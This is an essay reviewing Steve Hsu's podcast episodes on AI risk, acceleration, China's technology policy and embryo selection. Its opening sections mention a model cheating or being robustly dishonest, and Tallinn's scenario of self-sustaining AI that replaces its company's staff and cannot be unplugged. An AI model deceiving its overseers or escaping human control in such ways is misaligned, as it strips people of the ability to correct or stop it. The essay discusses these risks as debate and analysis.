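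One of the filmmakers asked whether the theory could be used to detect a model cheating. Hoogland said it was incomplete and not yet ready for strong claims about real systems, though he thinks it is the best starting point. The λ/n result is about new data of the same kind as the training data, but Hoogland worries about how models will act in situations unlike anything in training. A flat valley also doesn't show that a model's goals are good, since a model could be robustly dishonest. He is even less sure that the labs would adopt the work in time to matter.

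Hsu is skeptical of guarantees in general. He said he had argued for some fifteen years with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known doomers, that nobody would ever prove a superhuman AI safe. Hoogland answered with a more modest plan, which he credits to the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Researchers would have two AIs debate a question and use game theory to prove that the best strategy for both leads to an honest answer. They would then use learning theory to estimate how close training has come to that strategy. They would never reach certainty, but more computing would give them more confidence. Hsu said he didn't find that implausible.

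### Tallinn in 2020, 2024 and 2026

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He is the podcast's first three-time guest, so his interviews show how his views have changed.

In *Jaan Tallinn*, a Manifold episode from the first months of the COVID pandemic, Tallinn named AI, biology and "unknown unknowns" as the three things most likely to wipe out humanity. He described AI as handing human decisions to machines, and compared humanity to a chief executive who gets more done by delegating but has less control. He especially wanted people to keep deciding how AI develops and what happens to the environment. Machines, he said, don't need air and might find engineering easier without it.

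He wanted developers to think about the side effects of their work, but he didn't ask for a pause or give a probability. He had tried to interest other billionaires in the problem, with very little success. He also offered two arguments against his own position. Powerful AI might solve so many other problems that the risk would be worth taking, or it might keep people around because they are cheap. He didn't believe the first argument, but he gave it a nonzero chance of being right.

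The next interview, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024), came out on 2 May, and Hsu's chapter list includes a call for a moratorium and a discussion of policy goals. The year before, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, had asked the labs to stop frontier development for six months. Tallinn has since explained that the deadline was partly meant to show that no pause would happen unless governments stepped in.

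By the third interview, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (episode 112), Tallinn was more specific about what he feared, which was self-sustaining AI that would no longer need people to build or run anything. He asked listeners to imagine an AI company that replaces its staff one by one, and finally its chief executive, and keeps operating. In this scenario, robots build the data centers, the economy shifts toward serving machines, and farms lose the competition for land. He responded to the argument that we can always pull the plug by pointing out that nobody managed to do so with COVID.

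He told Hsu that the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than a billion on safety. Hoogland's guess for safety was half a billion, so the two roughly agree. (The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the trillion pays for data centers that also serve ordinary customers.)

When Greer asked for his "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, Tallinn declined to give one because he feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. He said that if he quit working on the problem and spent his time dancing, we would be "80% doomed or something". That figure assumes a world without his efforts, so it isn't his actual forecast. It also can't show that he has become more pessimistic, because he gave no number in 2020. He now expects AI of this kind in years, not decades. In 2020, he didn't object when Hsu described existential risk as perhaps 100 or 200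 years off.

His remedies have changed more clearly. Seventeen years ago he was funding a few obscure research groups. Later he and the institute lobbied legislators, but he says this has made little progress with the current US administration. Now he wants to build public demand for rules, so that politicians have a reason to act. He insists on talking about extinction directly, though warnings about job losses would persuade people more easily.

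Hsu mentioned that an AI had guessed Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at about $10 billion, and Tallinn didn't dispute it. Tallinn said he had turned down a board seat to avoid a conflict of interest, but he still owns part of a company that he wants governments to restrain. If anything, the stake makes his call for restraint more credible, unless the rules turned out to protect the biggest labs from competition.

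### The case for acceleration

Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google X and tweeted anonymously as Beff Jezos. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that advocates advancing technology as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has put a lot of its money into AI safety. Verdon now runs Extropic, a company developing a new kind of chip for AI, so he would gain from the rapid progress he advocates.

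Accelerationism has an older source in the philosopher Nick Land. In *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, Hsu discussed him with Matt Southey, who wrote a doctorate on Land and works as an editor for an AI safety organization. In the 1990s Land saw markets as a process with its own logic, in which capital produces technology, technology gathers more capital, and the loop ends in superintelligence regardless of what anyone wants. Verdon calls himself a Landian in this respect and is delighted by the prospect. Tallinn also thinks Land described the loop correctly, but he wants to break it.

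Verdon bases his ethics on physics. Every living thing has to capture energy to keep itself going, so he measures a civilization's progress by how much usable energy it captures. He says pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether you are likely to survive, and people who maximize pleasure end up with slot machines and TikTok. Energy capture can be measured, but that doesn't show it is good. A civilization of machines with no inner life could score very highly. Tallinn, who grew up in the Soviet Union, distrusts lofty abstractions like this and thinks a grand future should also be good "by human lights".

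Verdon's better argument is that a society without variation will stagnate and eventually die. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection improves a population faster when its members vary more. Startups work similarly, since most fail and a few make up for the rest. Verdon says that doomers want to get rid of variation because uncertainty makes them anxious.

Hsu replied that doomers would happily accept as much variety as possible if the risk of losing everyone were very low. Verdon said you can't make that trade, because the extremes also produce the great discoveries. However, Fisher's result is about a population in which some members fail and others carry on. An investor can lose nine companies out of ten and still get rich, but there is only one human species, so the argument fails in the case doomers care about.

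Verdon also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that people bring about the futures they dwell on. He says AI doom becomes less likely if people stop obsessing over it. The idea has some merit. Verdon argues that the doomers' vivid picture of AGI gave the heads of the labs a product to aim for. Hoogland points out that training models on human ratings, which made modern chatbots possible, came out of safety research, to the regret of many in the field. In episode 105, Jeremy Nixon also rejects the apocalyptic framing.

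Tallinn argued in 2020 that worrying about a disaster is often how people avoid it. His example was the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. He said that thinking about the danger did not make it happen, and that it would have been mad not to check.

### Pausing, and who would hold the power

Verdon doubts that a pause could work. Even if the United States and China signed an agreement, he expects that both would cheat, because there is so much to gain. Hsu says enforcement would have to cover the whole world, because if everyone stopped except Singapore, Singapore would win. He adds that whoever ran the controls could dominate everyone else. Verdon says central power also attracts people who want power. He thinks Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is a good man, but that somebody worse could take over the company.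 Verdon would rather spread AI as widely as possible, through open models and a kind of Second Amendment for computing hardware.

This is the most serious objection to a pause that anyone makes in these interviews. But a pause may need less control than Verdon suggests, at least at first. Tallinn notes that governments have held back human cloning and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. Training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centers, which are much easier to find than Verdon's "person in a basement". His objection would be stronger if training became cheap.

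Tallinn also sees too much power in too few hands, but he thinks the race between labs has already concentrated it. He quotes a friend as saying that the people who will decide the future of the world would fit in an elevator. He wants rules for all labs because a lab that stops on its own just drops out while the others carry on. Verdon is right that badly written rules could entrench those same few people. But his own solution, giving everyone powerful AI, would also give it to people who want to build weapons with it. He says better AI will defend us, but he doesn't explain why defense would keep up.

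In April 2026 Tallinn called Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Mythos the first serious counterexample to his view that labs won't restrain themselves. He also noted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had spoken in January in favor of a slowdown. Greer asked why OpenAI's Sam Altman hadn't, and Tallinn didn't know. In September Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow down, according to Axios. So the heads of the labs are more open to a slowdown than Verdon's argument would suggest, although carrying one out would be much harder than calling for it.

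How much to trust such statements depends on who makes them. Ngo, who has worked for two of the labs, said in Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers*, released on 9 April 2026, that he left DeepMind to study philosophy because everyone was more confused than he had expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments for existential risk rested on. Altman then recruited him over Facebook as OpenAI's in-house futurist. Ngo told Hsu that Altman has an earnest mode and a Machiavellian one, and is so good at both that people are shocked when he switches. He said he was relying only on what is publicly known about OpenAI's various dramas. Hsu admitted that he defends Altman by reflex and disclosed that Altman had been an early investor in one of Hsu's startups.

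Hoogland's position is between Tallinn's and Verdon's. He would love more time and could support some versions of a pause, but he fears that a bad law could lock the world into permanent stagnation. Hsu told him about a war game at the Tate Modern in London in which Hsu led the Chinese side. When China and the United States both announced AI that could improve itself, the players agreed to a pause and to inspections of each other's labs. Hsu learned afterward that the American team had planned to launch its nuclear weapons if the talks failed.

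### Where Hsu stands

After their formal interview, Hsu told Hoogland that his p(doom) was "probably about the same as yours". Hoogland's was 10 to 90%. Hsu is more pessimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what people want. Hoogland suspects it will look fairly simple in retrospect, while Hsu thinks it will be quite hard because there are so many possible minds. Hsu supports safety research and wants more theory.

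Hsu disagrees with the doomers about what is at stake. He told Verdon that if "some ape-like thing" is still running the show in the far future, something has gone very badly wrong. He imagines superhuman machines exploring the universe, still able to ask themselves what a Berkeley safety researcher of 2026 would have thought. He compares them to a son who goes off and does heroic things his father didn't choose. Hoogland shares some of this transhumanism, but wants people to have a say in what comes next rather than leave it to chance. Hsu attributes his attitude to temperament. He grew up with terrible computers and used to fear he wouldn't live to see any of this.

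The host roughly agrees with the doomers about how likely disaster is and with the accelerationists about how much there is to gain. This makes him a good interviewer for both, but he doesn't press them equally hard. He told Hoogland that many people building the models expect safety research to fail, asked whether Timaeus could succeed without a long pause, and challenged the idea of guarantees. With Verdon he raised the doomers' objections, and twice came back to the point that many people don't want humans to disappear. But he usually accepted Verdon's reply and moved on, and he made the argument about world government himself. He joked that most doomers have an anxiety disorder, and closed with "Don't be a doomer." He never asked what would stop someone from using an open model to make a weapon, or whether Extropic's interests had shaped Verdon's views.

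Hsu also adjusts what he says to suit his guest. With Tallinn, he brought up rumors of a "successionist death cult" inside the big labs, made up of people who dislike humans and look forward to a worthy replacement. Tallinn guessed that 10 or 15% of people there might think that way. Hsu didn't mention his own hopes for machine descendants. Unlike the people he described, he likes humans and wants them remembered, but his hopes are close enough to their view that Tallinn could usefully have questioned him about them.

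## How the podcast extends the blog's arguments on China and genomics

Hsu wrote about China and genetics on his blog, Information Processing, long before he had a podcast. The blog has since moved from Blogspot to Substack, and many of its recent posts accompany an episode, including the one that announced the GPT-5 physics paper.

Hsu picks the evidence and makes the argument himself on the blog, but podcast guests can tell him things he doesn't know, and some disagree with him. He also uses the podcast to report on his travels, and opened a March 2026 episode with his trip to Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai, covering the talent at Tsinghua University and the state of Chinese robotics.

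In 2001, while running SafeWeb, Hsu told a newspaper that the company would help open China. His podcast episodes on China are mostly about how much the country has achieved without becoming an open society.

### Why China caught up

Early in the podcast's second run, Hsu talked to Jon Y of the YouTube channel Asianometry about Taiwan, Huawei and the machines that make semiconductors. In 2024 Hsu ended *AI Global Odyssey* with a chapter on Chinese language models and how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. That was months before DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made headlines around the world.

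China has been advancing in electric cars, batteries, robots, drugs and AI at once, so Hsu looks for causes that these industries share. In a September 2025 interview with Kyle Chan, a Princeton sociologist who studies industrial policy, he named three: China has a very large number of young engineers, its government knows which fields matter and funds them, and the government then lets companies compete in the market to survive.

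Hsu emphasizes talent most. He thinks that by most measures China has about as much human capital as the rest of the world combined. He also guesses that only a quarter of American computer science graduates know enough mathematics to read a paper on LLMs. Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek intern whom Hsu interviewed in May 2025, is an example of China's talent. Wang studied at Renmin University, in an AI school that was about five years old, and did frontier research as an undergraduate. Two of his later projects cost less than $1,000, because he could test his ideas on small models. But he had left for a doctorate at Northwestern, and he guessed that the strongest students split about evenly between China and the United States.

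Chan's own research suggests that talent isn't enough. He compared the railways of China and India, which were at a similar level as late as the 1990s. People who had worked in both countries told him that India's engineers were extremely good, but he found that the difference was in organization. China gave its high-speed lines to project companies, some with a hundred people or fewer, which could make decisions and took the blame if they went wrong. In India, divisions had overlapping authority, so officials sent even mundane decisions to the top. A competent state may matter more than Hsu's emphasis on talent implies.

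### Industrial maximalism

Chan calls the views of Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, "industrial maximalism." Lu thinks China should keep all its industries and expand them, whereas Western economists often say it makes too much and should consume more. He denies that there is a glut, even in steel. On this view, industrial capacity is mostly a society's ability to organize production, and factories are only the visible part. Chan adds that industries depend on each other, so losing one can damage many others. Hsu gives the example of Apple, which taught Chinese suppliers how to build its phones. Chinese companies learned from this and now make phones that Hsu considers more innovative than the iPhone.

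The idea goes back to the "Industrial Party", an internet movement rather than a political party. Jian Lian, a member who used to invest for a state fund, told Hsu in November 2025 that it developed on Chinese message boards in the early 2000s. Its members thought China should focus less on shopping apps and more on steel, chemicals and machine tools.

Jian also described how the movement influenced policy. In 2012 a friend of his with an engineering degree wrote a 10,000-character paper on semiconductors. The friend had a classmate in the industry ministry, and the paper reached a deputy prime minister, who liked it. The government launched a large chip fund in 2014. Hsu takes this as evidence that Chinese policy doesn't all come from the top. It does show that an outsider can supply an idea, but this one needed a contact in the ministry and a deputy prime minister's approval.

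State money also helps answer a question from the blog. After Hsu posted *Shenzhen is the Technology Capital of the World, with Taylor Ogan*, an interview with an American who runs a fund that invests in Chinese technology companies, a reader asked who allocates capital among all those companies. According to Jian, national and local governments run venture funds that invest when private investors won't. His example is the carmaker BYD, which was short of cash when it tried to sell about 15 billion yuan of new shares. A national fund bought 10% of them, and Jian thinks the sale would have failed otherwise.

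All this investment leaves profits thin. In *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*, Lou told Hsu about a drone fair in Shenzhen where every niche had some 200 competitors, and he doubted that any of them made money. Chan expects Lu would answer that cheap, good products help consumers everywhere, which is true, but that does little for shareholders or for foreign workers whose factories close. Hsu asked Jian whether Chinese shares would beat the S&P 500 over ten years, and even Jian said probably not.

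(Hsu told Jian that he has big holdings in BYD and in Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Ogan's fund also gains if Chinese technology does well.)

### Did US sanctions help?

Hsu argued in *Huawei and the US-China Chip War* (September 2023) that American sanctions had solved a coordination problem for China, and he discussed the idea again with Jian. Before the sanctions, Chinese chip factories had little reason to buy local equipment. Japanese equipment was reliable, while an untested local product might ruin a large share of the chips. Local suppliers therefore had too few customers to improve. Jian said that even Huawei preferred Western parts. Once the United States cut off Huawei and other companies saw that they could be next, they all had to buy local at the same time, which gave the suppliers the orders and practice they needed.

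This argument is partly persuasive. China already had the ambition, having launched its chip fund years before the sanctions, but the sanctions created the demand. Jian used the word "accelerated" to describe their effect.

But sanctions also do harm, and Hsu's best evidence comes from another guest, Zixuan Li, who runs product and AI strategy at Z.ai, a Beijing company of about 500 people that makes the GLM models. In an October 2025 episode, Li said Huawei's chips were perhaps 80% as good as Nvidia's for inference (running a finished model). He said they weren't mature for training new models, and that China didn't have enough training chips. Li also disputed the idea that the state props up China's AI companies. Z.ai got some support, but it had to find its own customers and bought only the chips it could afford. He said the company had no secret method and that its people just read papers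 and ran experiments.

The evidence since then is mixed. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, but they were some months behind the best American models. AFP reported in July that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January Z.ai had released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips, although such a model needs far less computing than a frontier LLM. So the sanctions haven't stopped Chinese labs from competing.

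But China hasn't overtaken the United States in AI either, and computing power is a likely reason. Mallaby titled his 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, of the podcast ChinaTalk, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and it can't sell them to China. Jian said he wasn't worried, because China has plenty of engineers for that kind of problem. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips.

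Whether the sanctions were a mistake depends largely on how much a short lead in AI matters. Hsu told Chan that people in Silicon Valley who accept his figures on Chinese industry are usually left hoping that American AI will suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else's. If that happens, a delay of a year or two could matter more than anything China gained from the sanctions. If AI spreads gradually, the delay looks too small to justify having spurred China to build a new chip industry.

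### Dan Wang's objections

In January 2026, Hsu interviewed Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society". They agreed about a lot. Wang rejects the idea that the West invents things and China merely scales them up, pointing out that Bell Labs invented the solar panel and China now dominates the industry. He has also criticized US export controls for pushing China toward self-sufficiency. His objections are mostly about politics.

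The Industrial Party's account of Chinese history is about what foreigners did to China, from the Opium War to the Japanese invasion. Wang asked about the "quarter century of self humiliation" after 1949, when tens of millions of people died under the Communist Party. Hsu replied that nationalists forgive suffering more easily when their own side caused it, and added that he wasn't justifying this. That explains the nationalists' attitude, but Wang's point is that engineers in power can do enormous damage. A missile engineer helped shape the one-child policy, and the state locked down Shanghai, a city of 25 million, under zero COVID.

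Hsu gave the argument an industrial maximalist might make, that China is in an undeclared war and can relax once it has won. Wang doesn't believe China will ever relax, because its leaders learn to be paranoid as part of their training. He wants them to start relaxing now. Hsu noted that America had its own McCarthy era and said he didn't know whether China would change.

Wang thinks successful people in China feel insecure. The party disciplined around a million officials in a year, and Xi Jinping sent his own daughter to Harvard. Hsu knows many Chinese researchers who would now rather go home. He thought it mattered whether China would lose half of its top people or only 10%, since with the smaller loss it might still have far more talent than the United States. Wang said, from memory, that about 90% of leading AI researchers in the United States had stayed there. Hsu's evidence came from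 his "best spy", a Californian doing a doctorate at Tsinghua, who finds Beijing livelier than Stanford because academics in Beijing work closely with companies like ByteDance. Hsu admitted that this was one data point.

Hsu and Wang were closer on science. Both think authoritarian countries can do excellent research if they fund it, and Hsu remembers Soviet physicists who missed living in the secret cities, where the state had provided everything. Wang still thinks a genius would do better in a country where he was free to complain about things like the harvest.

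### War and foreign policy

Hsu's episodes on war also deal with China's rivalry with America. In June 2025 Hsu and TP Huang, who posts about Chinese technology, discussed an air battle between India and Pakistan in which more than 100 fighters fired from beyond visual range. They asked whether Pakistan's Chinese missiles outperform Western ones, and what that would mean for a war between China and the United States. With Alf, Hsu has discussed China's Victory Day parade, Taiwan, Venezuela and the Iran war, which they call the first missile war. Another guest, the antiwar activist Scott Horton, blames Washington for provoking the war in Ukraine. Listeners should expect a point of view, since Hsu's notes for that episode refer to "the Russia Hoax" as if the term were undisputed.

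### From edited babies to chosen embryos

Hsu's writing on genetics drew criticism well before 2020. When Michigan State hired him in 2012, critics brought up old blog posts in which he had called race "clearly" a valid biological concept and had left open whether groups differ in more than superficial ways. He went on to advise the Cognitive Genomics Lab at BGI, a Chinese genomics institute, and in 2014 he published an essay on superintelligent humans. His main genomics episodes since then have covered a narrower subject, differences between embryos from the same parents.

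The podcast's first episode discussed gene-edited twins. The scientist He Jiankui had targeted a single gene in their DNA to protect them from HIV. Height, intelligence and the risk of most common diseases depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody can yet safely edit that many. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, as saying such editing "may be quite a few years away".

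In embryo selection, a company tests a couple's IVF embryos and the couple chooses one, without changing any DNA. In *Steve Hsu Q&A* (February 2022), Hsu explained the process and its economics, and said that testing the whole genome also significantly increases pregnancies per transfer. In *Polygenics and Machine SuperIntelligence; Billionaires, Philo-semitism, and Chosen Embryos* (January 2026), he covered the past year's progress in prediction and billionaires' interest in it.

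The tests produce a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up many small effects:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2). Each β is the variant's estimated effect, which researchers get by comparing the DNA and traits of hundreds of thousands of people.

### How much does choosing gain?

Suppose a couple picks the highest-scoring of n embryos. Compared with picking at random, the expected gain is:

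gain = Eₙ × r × σ/√2

Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, r is the score's correlation with the trait, and σ is the trait's standard deviation in the population. The √2 is there because siblings share a lot of DNA, so the variance in scores among children of the same parents is only about half that in the population.

IQ has a σ of 15. For r, take 0.4, which is roughly what Herasight reported for its IQ score in 2025. With five embryos, E₅ is 1.16, so the gain is 1.16 × 0.4 × 15/√2, or 4.9 points. The table also gives the gain if the true correlation is only half as large:

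| Embryos | Eₙ | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 points | 3.3 points |

These are averages. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the best-scoring of five embryos would be smarter than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three. The table also assumes every embryo could become a baby. In practice, some transfers fail, and many IVF patients start with only a few embryos.

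Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote a more exciting number from Hsu, who said people would be interested in a test that gave them a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". This is closer to the table's figures than it sounds, because a small shift in an average has a large effect at the extremes. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and choosing the best of ten embryos at r = 0.4 would roughly triple that, to about one in 240. But almost all children chosen this way would still score below 145, and MIT doesn't admit people by IQ.

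### Why scores do worse within families

A score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help you choose between siblings. Suppose well-off families carry certain variants more often. Their children do better at school, partly because of the money, but the variants can look responsible for the whole difference in a study. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies made this kind of mistake. Parents' genes can also affect a child who didn't inherit them, for example by making the parents more likely to read to their children. Neither effect helps to tell embryos apart, because they would all grow up in the same family.

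The fix is to check, in pairs of siblings, whether the one with the higher score has more of the trait. Scores for height keep most of their effect, while scores for years of education lose about half. An r measured in unrelated people can therefore make the formula greatly overestimate the gain, which is why the table has a second column of gains.

Alex Young, a statistical geneticist at UCLA, works on these family-based methods. He told Hsu in May 2026 that papers on embryo selection from around 2018 and 2019 had been too pessimistic. His own calculations were more favorable, and he expected the scores to improve as the datasets grew. He was right that they would improve, but more data from unrelated people mostly makes a score more precise, and the score can also capture the same family effects more precisely. Most of the data also comes from people of European ancestry, so the scores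 usually work less well for everyone else.

Martschenko and Trejo worry about a society of genetic haves and have-nots, as in the film *Gattaca*. Defenders of embryo selection usually reply that IVF patients must choose an embryo anyway, so they may as well choose with more information. That's a reasonable answer to the charge that choosing is wrong in itself, but it doesn't address who can afford the test. Public funding might address that problem. In his 2022 episode, Hsu asked whether the savings from catching breast cancer early would pay for genotyping every woman, and one could make a similar case for screening embryos for disease. Persuading taxpayers to fund embryo selection for an advantage in college admissions would be much harder.

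Hsu has a direct interest in embryo selection as a founder of Genomic Prediction, which sells tests for embryos. The biography in his episode notes names the company but doesn't give the size of his stake. Young isn't neutral either, since he helped develop Herasight's algorithms (Khan, 2025). The two companies compete, but both benefit if the public accepts embryo selection. Hsu gave Wang over an hour to disagree with him about China, but his 2022 and January 2026 episodes on embryo selection had no guest, and in May he talked to an ally. When Khan covered embryo selection on his own podcast, he brought on two guests with very different positions.
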